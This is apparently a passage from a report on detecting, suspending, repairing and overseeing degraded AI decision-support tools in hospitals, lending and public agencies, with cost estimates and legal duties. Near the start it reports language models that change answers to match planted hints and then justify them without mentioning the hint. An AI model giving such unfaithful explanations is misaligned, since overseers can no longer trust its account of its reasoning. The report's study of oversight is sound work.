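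The dispute is over whether reviewers can know the system's reasoning and whether they can judge it. Some models' reasoning is easy to know. The model that predicts cancer patients' emergency visits bases its score on how many similar past patients made such a visit, so a clinician can see the actual grounds for the score by looking at those patients. For other models, software estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score. A language model's written explanation is less dependable because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers have added hints to questions and found that a model may change its answer to match the hint, then justify the new answer without mentioning the hint.

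Reviewers may also be wrong about what counts as good reasoning. In the bail study, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so if they had audited it, they would have marked many of its better recommendations as mistakes. But at the hotline, the screeners were often right to disagree with a faulty score. A review of the reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the reviewer has information that the system lacks than when both have the same facts and differ only in how they weigh them.

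Even a perfect account of the reasoning can't reveal every relationship shift. If a disease starts to affect younger people, a low score for a 30-year-old will still look sensible to a doctor who learned that young people are safe. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking how much each input contributes to a model's predictions over time, and cite a model in which the importance of breathing-related inputs changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. They write that this can reveal relationship shifts as well as input shifts. But unless someone retrains the model, these contributions depend only on the inputs, so they stay the same if the inputs do.

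An owner can find out how far to trust these reviews at a particular site by having reviewers record whether they consider each recommendation well founded, then comparing their verdicts with the eventual outcomes. If, for example, 40% of the recommendations they criticised turn out to be wrong, compared with 7% of those they approved, a rise in criticism is a useful early warning. If the two figures are about the same, reviewers may still find missing or outdated data, but the owner shouldn't use their verdicts to estimate how often the system is wrong.

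## Stopping, falling back and repairing

An alarm prevents no harm until someone acts on it. In the hypothetical hospital, the degraded tool makes about 113 extra wrong recommendations before the alarm sounds. It then makes five extra ones each day until someone stops or repairs it, so a three-week response would add another 105.

### From alarm to correction

The response has eight steps, some of which can overlap. For example, the owner can switch the system off before anyone knows the cause, or look for the cause while still confirming the alarm.

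| Step | What it involves | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Checking that the decline is real | Waiting for more outcomes, or a history of false alarms |
| Limit or suspend | Stopping the recommendations, everywhere or only where they are bad | Nobody on duty has the authority |
| Switch to the fallback | Making decisions without the system | Too few staff, or staff out of practice |
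| Find the cause | Tracing the decline to a change in the software, the data or the world | Missing change logs, overlapping faults, or records that only the vendor has |
| Repair | Undoing, fixing, adjusting or replacing something | The vendor's schedule, a regulator's approval, or too few recent outcomes |
| Test | Trying the repaired system on new cases | The outcome lag, which starts again |
| Restore | Switching the system back on and restarting the monitoring | Operators who no longer trust it |
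| Put past decisions right | Finding the people affected and reviewing their cases | No saved inputs or scores |

An owner can remove some of these delays before launch. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how a laboratory's AI system should behave when it fails and at what point staff should escalate a problem.

### When to switch the system off

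Switching off a degraded system helps only if people make better decisions without it. Suppose operators in the hypothetical hospital notice and correct 40% of the wrong recommendations and accept all the others. Suppose also that, working alone, they would get eight of the day's 100 decisions wrong.

| State of the tool | Wrong recommendations a day | Wrong decisions with the tool | Wrong decisions without it |
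|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Degraded | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Badly degraded | 30 | 18 | 8 |

Switching off a healthy tool causes two more wrong decisions a day, while switching off the degraded one prevents only one. The owner should therefore be at least two-thirds sure that the alarm is true before suspending the tool. Switching off a badly degraded tool would prevent ten wrong decisions a day, so the owner needs to be only one-sixth sure that the fault is that severe. Signs of a severe fault therefore justify stopping the tool at once and confirming the fault later.

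A mild alarm is worth checking before acting on it. If the hospital has one false alarm a year and one real decline every two years, only a third of its alarms are true. Experts could review the 200 most recent recommendations without waiting for outcomes. A healthy tool would have 25 or more errors among them about one time in seven, and the degraded tool about six times in seven. Finding that many errors would raise the probability of a real decline from 33% to about 75%. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 33 hours, which five experts could finish in a day.

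Even then, suspension would prevent only 0.25 wrong decisions a day on average, whereas a successful repair would prevent three. With a mild decline, the owner's time is better spent finding the cause than debating whether to stop.

The owner can also limit the system instead of suspending it. If the fault affects one clinic or scanner, staff can switch off the recommendations there and keep them elsewhere. Telling operators to be careful is a weaker measure, as the Paderborn experiments showed.

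### What happens when people lose the aid

The case for switching off AI support depends on how well people can still decide alone. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* with 291 people recruited online in Britain. Participants made 60 decisions about which of two investments would pay more. Before each decision they saw four expert opinions, whose reliability followed a hidden but stable pattern, and afterwards they got feedback.

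For the first 30 decisions, 149 of the participants also saw predictions from a model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions then stopped without warning. The other 142 participants never saw any.

| Share of best choices | Decisions 1 to 30 | Decisions 31 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model for the first half | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

After losing the model, people did little better than the other group had at the start. They had apparently learned less about the pattern because they could rely on the model's predictions, and those who had trusted it most blindly struggled most without it. Over the whole experiment, though, the group with the model made more good choices (66.8% against 62.7%), so the model helped overall.

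The experiment took about half an hour and used a task that was new to everyone, so it shows that an aid can keep people from learning a skill, but not that it makes them lose one they already have. The result is therefore more relevant to a nurse who trained with a sepsis alert than to one who worked for ten years before the alert was introduced.

Evidence on whether professionals lose skill when they rely on software is mixed. Bauer and colleagues describe a 2018 case study of accountants at an IT company whose software handled fixed-asset accounting. The accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when they lost access to the software. Another researcher found that auditors who had used support software for a long time knew less about how to do an audit. But a study of business software in Egypt found no loss of skill, and employees there recognised that the software depended on their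 knowledge. These systems followed rules written by people, and a case study of one company can't show how common the problem is.

A small loss of staff skill could make suspending the tool the wrong choice. If unaided staff in the hypothetical hospital got 11 decisions wrong a day instead of 8, switching off the degraded tool would cause two extra wrong decisions a day. The owner would do better to leave it on during the repair, unless the fault was severe.

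An owner can measure the fallback by having staff work without the tool one day a month. On the original figures, this adds 24 wrong decisions a year. It also gives staff practice and yields 1,200 unaided decisions, enough to estimate the unaided error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Recording operators' judgements before they see the recommendation adds fewer wrong decisions, but people may think less carefully when they know advice is coming.

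The fallback can be an older scoring rule or a second colleague's opinion instead of unaided judgement, provided it doesn't use the same broken data. It also has to be ready before staff need it. The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked being unprepared for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of computer systems, second among its health technology hazards for 2026, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. A hospital that can't cope with such a loss will probably also struggle to do without a tool that staff use 100 times a day.

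### Finding the cause

The last time the CUSUM chart's total rose from zero roughly marks the start of a decline. The owner can then list the changes people made around that date. Feng and colleagues suggest that the monitoring team subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, so it hears of new treatment policies before they affect the model.

They also recommend drawing a fishbone diagram, with the fall in performance at the head and possible causes on the branches. The branches can group inputs by the device that measures them, and the team should look hardest at the inputs that most influence the score.

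Three checks narrow the search, and the two quickest need no outcomes:

1. Run a fixed set of old cases through the current system. If the answers differ from the saved ones, someone has changed the software or the model.
2. Compare the inputs that the system received with the original records. If they differ, the data feed is at fault.
3. Compare the scores with recent outcomes. If the scores still rank patients well but the predicted risks are wrong, the overall risk has probably changed. If the ranking has also got worse, the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed more deeply.

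Feng and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall because the mix of patients has changed or because of a relationship shift, so the owner should compare accuracy on similar patients before and after the decline.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a recent change | The decline began with that change | A good earlier version, and conditions that have not changed since |
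| Fix the data feed | The inputs don't match the records | Access to the database or interface at fault |
| Move the alert threshold | Scores rank cases well, but the system gives too many or too few alerts | A modest number of recent outcomes |
| Recalibrate | Scores rank cases well, but the predicted risks are wrong | A modest number of recent outcomes |
| Retrain | The ranking has got worse | Many recent outcomes that the system has not distorted |
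| Retire | Repairs keep failing, or people do as well without the system | A fallback that staff can sustain |

Undoing a change is usually the fastest fix because it requires no diagnosis, and Anthropic ended one of its 2025 faults this way. But if a laboratory has adopted a new code or doctors have started treating a disease differently, the earlier version of the model will fail too.

In year 2 of the calibration example from the start, patients with a score of 0.10 had a real risk of 20%, so a hospital that wanted alerts above 15% missed them. It could lower its alert threshold to 0.08, which would cover all 80 cases instead of 60 but produce 200 alerts instead of 100. Without recalibration, though, operators would still see "10%" beside patients whose risk was 20%.

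Recalibration changes the scores themselves, here from 0.10 to 0.20 and from 0.40 to 0.60. The original 15% rule then produces the same 200 alerts, and the displayed risks are right. Neither repair changes the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays at 0.71.

With more than two scores, a common method fits a straight line to the log-odds:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

p is the old predicted risk, q is the corrected one, a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. With the latest values of a and b for Kopanitsa's System A, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 65%.

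Recalibration estimates only two numbers, while retraining re-estimates how every input affects the outcome. Feng and colleagues note that because medical data accumulate slowly, simple updates can often be highly effective, while complex updates can fit chance patterns. An intermediate repair, which they call revision, combines the old prediction with a few variables that are likely to have shifted.

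Retiring the tool is the right choice if its owner can't keep it healthy for long enough. On the figures above, the tool prevents two wrong decisions a day when healthy and causes ten a day when badly degraded. It therefore does more harm than good if it spends more than a sixth of its time badly degraded.

### How a repair can fail

A repair can hide the fault it was meant to correct. In System A, the fall in calibration coincided with missing inputs. If the owner recalibrated the scores and someone later restored the missing data, the fault would be corrected twice, and a patient whose real risk was 80% would get a score of 65%. The owner should therefore check the data feed before adjusting the model.

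Retraining can do more damage, because treatment changes the outcomes from which the model learns. Suppose a hospital alerts staff to every patient with at least a 40% predicted risk of low blood pressure. Every six months, it has 100 patients whose risk is 60% without treatment. Staff treat the patients flagged by the alerts, which prevents three-quarters of the episodes. The model's owner retrains it every six months on outcomes from the previous six months.

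| Half-year | Risk the model predicts for these patients | Alerts | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trained on data from before launch | 60% | 100 | 15 |
| 2, retrained on half-year 1 | 15% | 0 | 60 |
| 3, retrained on half-year 2 | 60% | 100 | 15 |

The retrained model learns that these patients are safe, so it stops sending the alerts that had kept them safe. An ordinary test on the latest data would not prevent this, because the new model's prediction of 15% matches the share of patients who have episodes, while the old model's prediction of 60% looks badly wrong. Combining equal amounts of data from before and after launch would give a prediction of 37.5%, still too low for an alert.

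Real staff would treat some patients without an alert, so the swings would be smaller. The loop can also reinforce itself instead of swinging back and forth. Feng and colleagues cite research on predictive policing, in which software allocates patrols according to recorded crime. Police record more crime where they patrol, so software repeatedly retrained on those records can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

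The owner can reduce the problem by keeping records of who got an alert and who got treatment, and retraining on cases that the system did not influence. Using the fallback for a period provides some of these cases. Bauer and colleagues point out that after a major change, experts have to decide on their own until there are enough new data to retrain the model. If staff can no longer do that, the organisation loses both its fallback and its source of good training data.

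A model's predictions can also influence the people who judge the outcomes. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, in intensive care. Diagnosing delirium partly depends on judgement, so the assessors did not see the model's predictions.

Old evidence causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the risk for a group of patients swings between 10% in summer and 20% in winter. A model that always predicts 15% is wrong by at most five percentage points. If its owner continually recalibrates it on the latest month of known outcomes, the evidence is, on average, as old as the outcome lag plus 15 days.

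| Outcome lag | Average age of the evidence | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | Not applicable | 5 points |
| 14 days | 29 days | 2.5 points |
| 8 weeks | 71 days | 5.7 points |
| About 5½ months | 6 months | Almost 10 points |

A model recalibrated on evidence six months old predicts the summer's risk in winter. When risk follows a regular cycle, recalibration increases the largest error once the evidence is older than about a sixth of the cycle, or two months for a yearly cycle. If outcomes arrive slowly, the model's owner should estimate the seasonal pattern from several years of data instead of recalibrating to the latest figures.

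A model that learns only from recent cases may forget older patterns that still matter, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while one that learns from every past case may adapt too slowly. Feng and colleagues suggest replaying the update procedure on past data to see which approach would have worked better. They add that an update method guaranteed to improve the model on average can still make it worse for some patients or at some times.

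### Testing, restoring and reviewing past decisions

Testing a repair on old cases takes only hours, but those cases may not resemble current ones. A silent run, like the one before launch, uses current cases, but Yousef and colleagues note that it can't show how people will respond to the recommendations.

In the hypothetical hospital, a silent run on one week's recommendations takes 21 days because of the outcome lag. If the repair has worked, staying on the fallback during the run causes 42 avoidable wrong decisions. If it hasn't, staying on the fallback prevents 21 wrong decisions. After a mild fault, the owner should therefore restore the tool once the probability that the repair worked exceeds one in three, and then watch it closely. After a severe fault, the threshold is five in six, so a longer test is usually worthwhile.

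Once the tool is back on, the owner should reset the CUSUM to zero and check whether the healthy error rate is still 10%. Staff also need to hear what went wrong and what has changed, because their trust may not recover by itself.

By the time the alarm sounds, the hypothetical tool has made about 2,300 recommendations since it got worse, of which about 345 were wrong. Reviewing all 2,300 at ten minutes each would take about 383 hours. It is quicker to run the same cases through the repaired system and review only those where the recommendation changes. Reviewers should begin with decisions that someone can still reverse. An agency can reopen a refused benefit claim, but a hospital can do little about antibiotics that a patient should have received three weeks ago.

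This requires saved inputs. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is many times longer than the hypothetical fault, but shorter than the faults in the thyroid alert and QRISK2.

### Who can stop the system

When a hospital and a vendor share the work, Feng and colleagues expect the hospital to adjust the system for its own site and the vendor to make larger changes that need data from many sites. A hospital can recalibrate only if it can access the scores and the contract allows it. Before buying a system, it should therefore ask for notice of updates, a way to return to the previous version and a deadline for the vendor to respond to a reported fault.

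Neither vendors nor managers have a strong incentive to stop a faulty system. A vendor that admits a fault may lose sales. A manager who suspends the system gets complaints about the extra work, while nobody can point to the wrong decisions that the suspension prevented. Feng and colleagues argue that an independent body should do the monitoring because vendors have a conflict of interest, and that regulators should be able to suspend a system's licence if its performance declines at many sites.

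Agreeing on a rule in advance weakens these incentives, because the manager then has to justify ignoring it. At least one person on every shift should be able to suspend the system without asking permission. If only a committee that meets monthly could suspend it, the average wait would be 15 days, and the hypothetical tool would make 75 extra wrong recommendations in that time.

Operators also need to feel safe reporting problems. ECRI's 2026 advice is to encourage staff to speak up about AI and investigate what they report, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*.

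### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates.

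The Act calls an organisation that uses a system its deployer, and the company that supplies it is usually the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A hospital with such a reason could not wait for the vendor to agree that the system was faulty before suspending it.

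Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives a limit of 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Under the draft guidance, providers in some sectors would still report most incidents under their sector's own rules, and would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

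The draft also restricts changes to the system during the investigation, which could conflict with a quick repair. A provider should keep an exact copy of the faulty version before changing anything and tell the authority what it plans to do.

The amendment does not list the article on incident reporting among those it postpones. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for it. This makes sense because the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply before then. The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

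These duties can shorten the response, but the reporting deadline does little to help detection because it starts only when someone becomes aware of an incident. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% may also not produce any single case that someone recognises as an incident.

The Act's exemption for older systems could discourage repair. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If retraining an old credit model counted as a significant change, the lender or its vendor would have to meet all the new requirements at once, and might prefer to leave a mediocre model alone.

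### US rules on planned changes, and voluntary reporting

When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required AI medical devices to stay unchanged after approval. This kept out bad updates but also prevented vendors from repairing a model that had got worse. The FDA now lets manufacturers describe changes in advance, and its final guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

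The plan states which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application for each. The plan could include regular recalibration. Changes outside it may still need a new application, so the plan helps most with the kinds of decline that the manufacturer expected.

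The guidance doesn't oblige anyone to have a plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. The FDA's 2022 proposals relied on vendors to lead monitoring, according to Feng and colleagues. They suggested extending Sentinel, the agency's system for tracking the safety of products already on the market, to cover AI.

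US hospitals can also report faults voluntarily. ECRI, a nonprofit, has run a free and confidential reporting network for medical devices since 1972, and extended it to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender the result and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a hazard. Reports from several hospitals could together expose a fault in a vendor's model that looks like chance at any one of them. But ECRI can't order anyone to stop using a system, and it learns only of errors that someone has noticed and chosen to report.

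Many errors probably fail that test. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, about the previous year. In that time, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

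## Judging whether correction will come before large costs

An owner doesn't have to wait for a decline to find out what one would cost. Four numbers give a rough estimate:

cost = extra errors per day × share that operators do not override × cost per error × exposure time

In the hypothetical hospital, the degraded tool makes five extra wrong recommendations a day. If the response takes five days, the exposure time is 14 + 8.6 + 5 = 27.6 days, and the tool makes about 138 extra wrong recommendations during that time. If operators override a third of them, about 92 become wrong decisions.

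The cost per error is the hardest number to estimate because it varies so much between errors. Suppose one in five of the extra errors is a missed sepsis case that costs £20,000 on average, and the others are false alerts that cost £200 each in tests and nursing time. The 92 wrong decisions then cost about £383,000, and the missed cases account for 96% of that. Operators see mostly the false alerts, so an owner who relies on their complaints will underestimate the cost.

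Whether a cost is large depends on how much the tool helps when it works. Without the tool, staff in this hospital get eight of each day's 100 decisions wrong. When the tool works properly and staff override a third of its errors, they get about 6.7 wrong, so the tool prevents nearly 1,000 wrong decisions over two years. A decline in the tool's performance that adds 92 wrong decisions offsets less than a tenth of that benefit. The tool would have to stay degraded for about 290 days of the two years to offset all of it.

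### Which delay is worth shortening

The next table changes one thing at a time in the hospital, using the simple formula for detection delay.

| Change | Exposure time | Extra wrong recommendations | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 days | 138 | 92 |
| Accept one false alarm a month instead of one a year | 25.5 days | 128 | 85 |
| Stop the tool within one day of the alarm | 23.6 days | 118 | 79 |
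| Audit 50 cases a day instead of waiting for outcomes | 21 days | 105 | 70 |
| Operators override half of the errors, not a third | 27.6 days | 138 | 69 |
| Leave the tool on during a three-week repair | 43.6 days | 218 | 145 |

Better overrides help most here, but they are the hardest change to make, since the instruction to be cautious had little effect in the Paderborn experiments. The daily audit takes a lot of experts' time. Stopping the tool sooner requires only a rule about who may do it, but it helps less than it seems to. If the repair still takes five days, staff spend four of them without the tool and make about five more wrong decisions than they would with a working tool.

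Exposure time is the sum of three parts, so shortening a small part barely reduces the total. A lender who waits two years for outcomes gains almost nothing by responding in one day instead of five. For the thyroid alert, only faster detection would have mattered.

A small decline can cost as much as a large one, because it takes longer to detect:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Extra errors a day | Detection delay | Exposure time | Extra wrong recommendations |
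|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1 | 195 days | 214 days | 214 |
| 12% | 2 | 50 days | 69 days | 138 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.6 days | 27.6 days | 138 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.4 days | 21.4 days | 214 |
| 30% | 20 | 0.7 days | 19.7 days | 394 |

Each delay is for a chart tuned to that new error rate. A chart tuned to 15% would take far longer to reveal a rise to 11% or 12%, so small declines do more harm than these delays imply. Even an owner with a fast chart should therefore compare each year's error rate with the rate at launch.

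### One irreversible error

The formula multiplies an average cost by a number of errors. That works when there are many errors and none matters much more than the rest.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until it was walled off between 2013 and 2016. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps rank targets.

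The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the details come from officials who spoke to reporters. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

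The record was therefore wrong for about ten years, and usable evidence of the fault existed for more than six. The fault caused no harm until it led to 168 deaths in one attack, which no daily error rate would have predicted.

The accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. Former officials blamed people for feeding Maven old data, according to Military Times. But Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that investigators also found that staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In both accounts, the record went uncorrected even though a human commander gave approval.

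When errors can be catastrophic, the owner should estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe as well as the average cost. If one in 1,000 of the hospital's extra wrong decisions is fatal, the chance of at least one death from 92 of them is about 9%.

### Harm that accelerates

The formula also assigns the same harm to every day of exposure. Suppose criminals find a kind of payment that a bank's fraud system no longer flags. On the first day the system misses five extra frauds, but the criminals tell others, and the daily number doubles every week. After 27.6 days the bank has missed about 730 extra frauds, compared with 138 at a constant five a day. Correcting the fault a week sooner would prevent more than half of them, compared with a quarter at the constant rate.

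The harm from an error can also build up in one person's life. A family that wrongly loses a benefit may miss the rent in the first month and lose its home in the third. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, lists ruined credit, worse health and preventable death among the harms from such systems. Repaying the money a year later does not undo these harms.

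Sometimes the harm appears only after many steps. In *Low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover describes a disaster that requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. Someone who assessed each step separately would find no harm until the last one.

### One model failing at many sites

If 100 hospitals use the same vendor's model and it degrades everywhere at once, it makes 500 extra wrong recommendations a day. If each hospital monitors alone, the total reaches about 13,800 before the problem is corrected. If the hospitals pooled their outcomes, a chart with one false alarm a year would need only a few hours of data to detect the problem, but the total would still be about 9,600, because the 14-day outcome lag alone accounts for 7,000.

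When decision-makers share a model, a person wrongly refused by one is also less likely to be accepted by another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes this point about firms that decide whom to accept. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants and their errors are independent, all five will refuse one sound applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same score and threshold, all five will refuse one in ten.

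Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that people exaggerate this danger. Their main example is hiring. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and a firm that ranks candidates in the same order as its rivals still has to hire somebody. They accept that if each firm instead hired everyone above a fixed score, using different algorithms would lead to more offers. Lending and medical alerts are closer to that second case, since a lender can approve everyone who passes and a hospital has no quota of alerts. The objection to shared models is therefore stronger there than in hiring.

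Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm may make discrimination and other faults easier to detect, because the results trace back to one ranking. The pooled chart has the same advantage if somebody pools the data. Nobody compared results across practices during the years when TPP's heart-risk calculator was wrong.

Buying from several vendors may be a weaker precaution than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language models acting as traders and found that they failed together when they received adversarial information, and that using more providers did not remove the main cause. Trading is very different from sepsis prediction, but models that learn from similar records could share blind spots in the same way.

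### Collingridge on decisions that are easy to correct

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge asked how a society can control a technology whose effects it cannot foresee. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, the motor car would have been easy to redesign, but nobody could have predicted how it would affect the air.

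Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, and its costs should be small and take little time or money to remove. These criteria are close to the cost formula, with exposure time split into the time to discover a mistake and the time to repair it.

Large scale makes early correction harder. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes Collingridge's studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, which found that large units, long lead times and dependence on special infrastructure made mistakes slow and expensive to correct. A hospital that builds its staffing around an alert system becomes rigid in some of the same ways.

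Croy objects that the advice is hard to follow because being able to correct mistakes costs money. An owner who cannot predict how often or how badly a system will fail cannot know how much to spend on monitoring. Spending heavily on trivial or rare mistakes wastes money, and a pressing goal sometimes justifies a less flexible choice. This is a good objection to the claim that every technology should be as correctable as possible, but it is weaker for most decision-support systems, as Croy's own example suggests. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than those of the first cars. Similarly, before buying a sepsis alert, a hospital can look up other hospitals' results and measure the outcome lag from old records.

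### Five conditions for self-correction

Past failures and Collingridge's advice suggest five conditions for timely correction. Gaube and colleagues give three for a person who catches errors. The errors must be detectable, the person must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work.

Correction is more likely to come before large costs when errors are visible. At the Boston hospital, users immediately reported the mammogram suggestions for a baby boy, but nobody complained when the lead-test alert stopped. Many errors look like good work, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers AI incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it had consequences. Where the AI had little autonomy, the study found that 114 of 152 errors sat in a finished output that looked correct. The study chose incidents in which recovery had failed, so the proportion among all errors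 is probably lower.

Evidence of an error also leads to correction only if someone acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine the records of 95 failed tasks by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The agents were software, but people also failed to act on the 2019 note about Minab.

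**Outcomes arrive soon and completely.** The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if people get plentiful, accurate feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his example of a weather forecaster, who works in a kind environment because the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right.

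Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York hospital physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician believed that the tongue revealed the disease and felt each patient's tongue before predicting typhoid. The predictions always came true because the physician's hands were spreading the infection, so every outcome seemed to confirm the mistaken belief.

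Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they apply what they learned. They call the environment wicked, rather than kind, when the two differ systematically. Refusing loans and treating the patients a system flags both create such a difference. A larger sample of loans won't help because it still leaves out the people who were refused. A changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as with the seasons. The researchers suggest building kind environments, for example through simulations with immediate results. A supervisor does this by planting known errors.

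**Single errors are small and reversible.** A programmer who gets poor code from Claude can reject it and ask again, but nobody could reverse the strike on Minab. Repairing the system also may not undo its effects. Wang and colleagues found that returning the agents to their earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures, and they note that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

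**A working fallback exists.** Doctors could work around the faulty heart-risk calculator in SystmOne by typing in the data by hand. The accountants in Bauer and colleagues' example had no such fallback once their software was gone.

**The owner is able and willing to stop the system.** The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts when nurses complained, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency let its fraud system run for 22 months without staff review. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as requiring real power to change, suspend or end a system's use. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

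### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines the third condition mathematically in *Low stakes alignment*. The essay is about training AI systems to do what people want, but the definition applies more widely. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may do badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the total harm is large.

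Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, below a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The limit on total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. With 100 times as many decisions, it is only ten times as high, so the limit on average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. But the limit is of little use unless ρk, the damage the system could do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with everything at stake.

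The hypothetical hospital makes about 2,760 decisions (k) during the 27.6 days of exposure. The cost formula uses the average cost of an error, while ρ is the worst possible cost of a decision, which here is a death. By Christiano's standard, ρk is about 2,760 deaths, so the hospital isn't a low-stakes setting even though the expected cost of a decline is modest. To bring it closer to one, the owner would have to make the worst single error less serious, for instance by having a nurse check every patient the tool rates as safe.

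A proof of the mathematical result exists for simple models. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but cannot prove it. Christiano also acknowledges that feedback on some decisions takes years, and that a situation can get worse through many small steps, none of which people understand. Retraining helps only if the new data are sound. The blood pressure model in the earlier example was retrained on unsound data and unlearned its own alerts.

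### The argument that human supervision is enough

Supporters of human supervision often leave their reasoning unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. When a system gets worse, its errors leave evidence.
2. The people who supervise it notice enough of that evidence to recognise a decline.
3. Once they do, they can correct it.
4. The harm done before then is small, or someone can undo it.

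If all four are true, a supervised system will correct itself before large costs accrue.

The first premise holds for most technical faults, even if the only evidence is in a log. It fails when the outcome is never observed, as with a refused applicant. The second premise is the weakest on the evidence so far, because people in experiments adjusted slowly to worse advice even when they got immediate feedback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors. The paper is about AI agents, which act on their own. An operator who decides each case has more chances to intervene but is still reviewing outputs.

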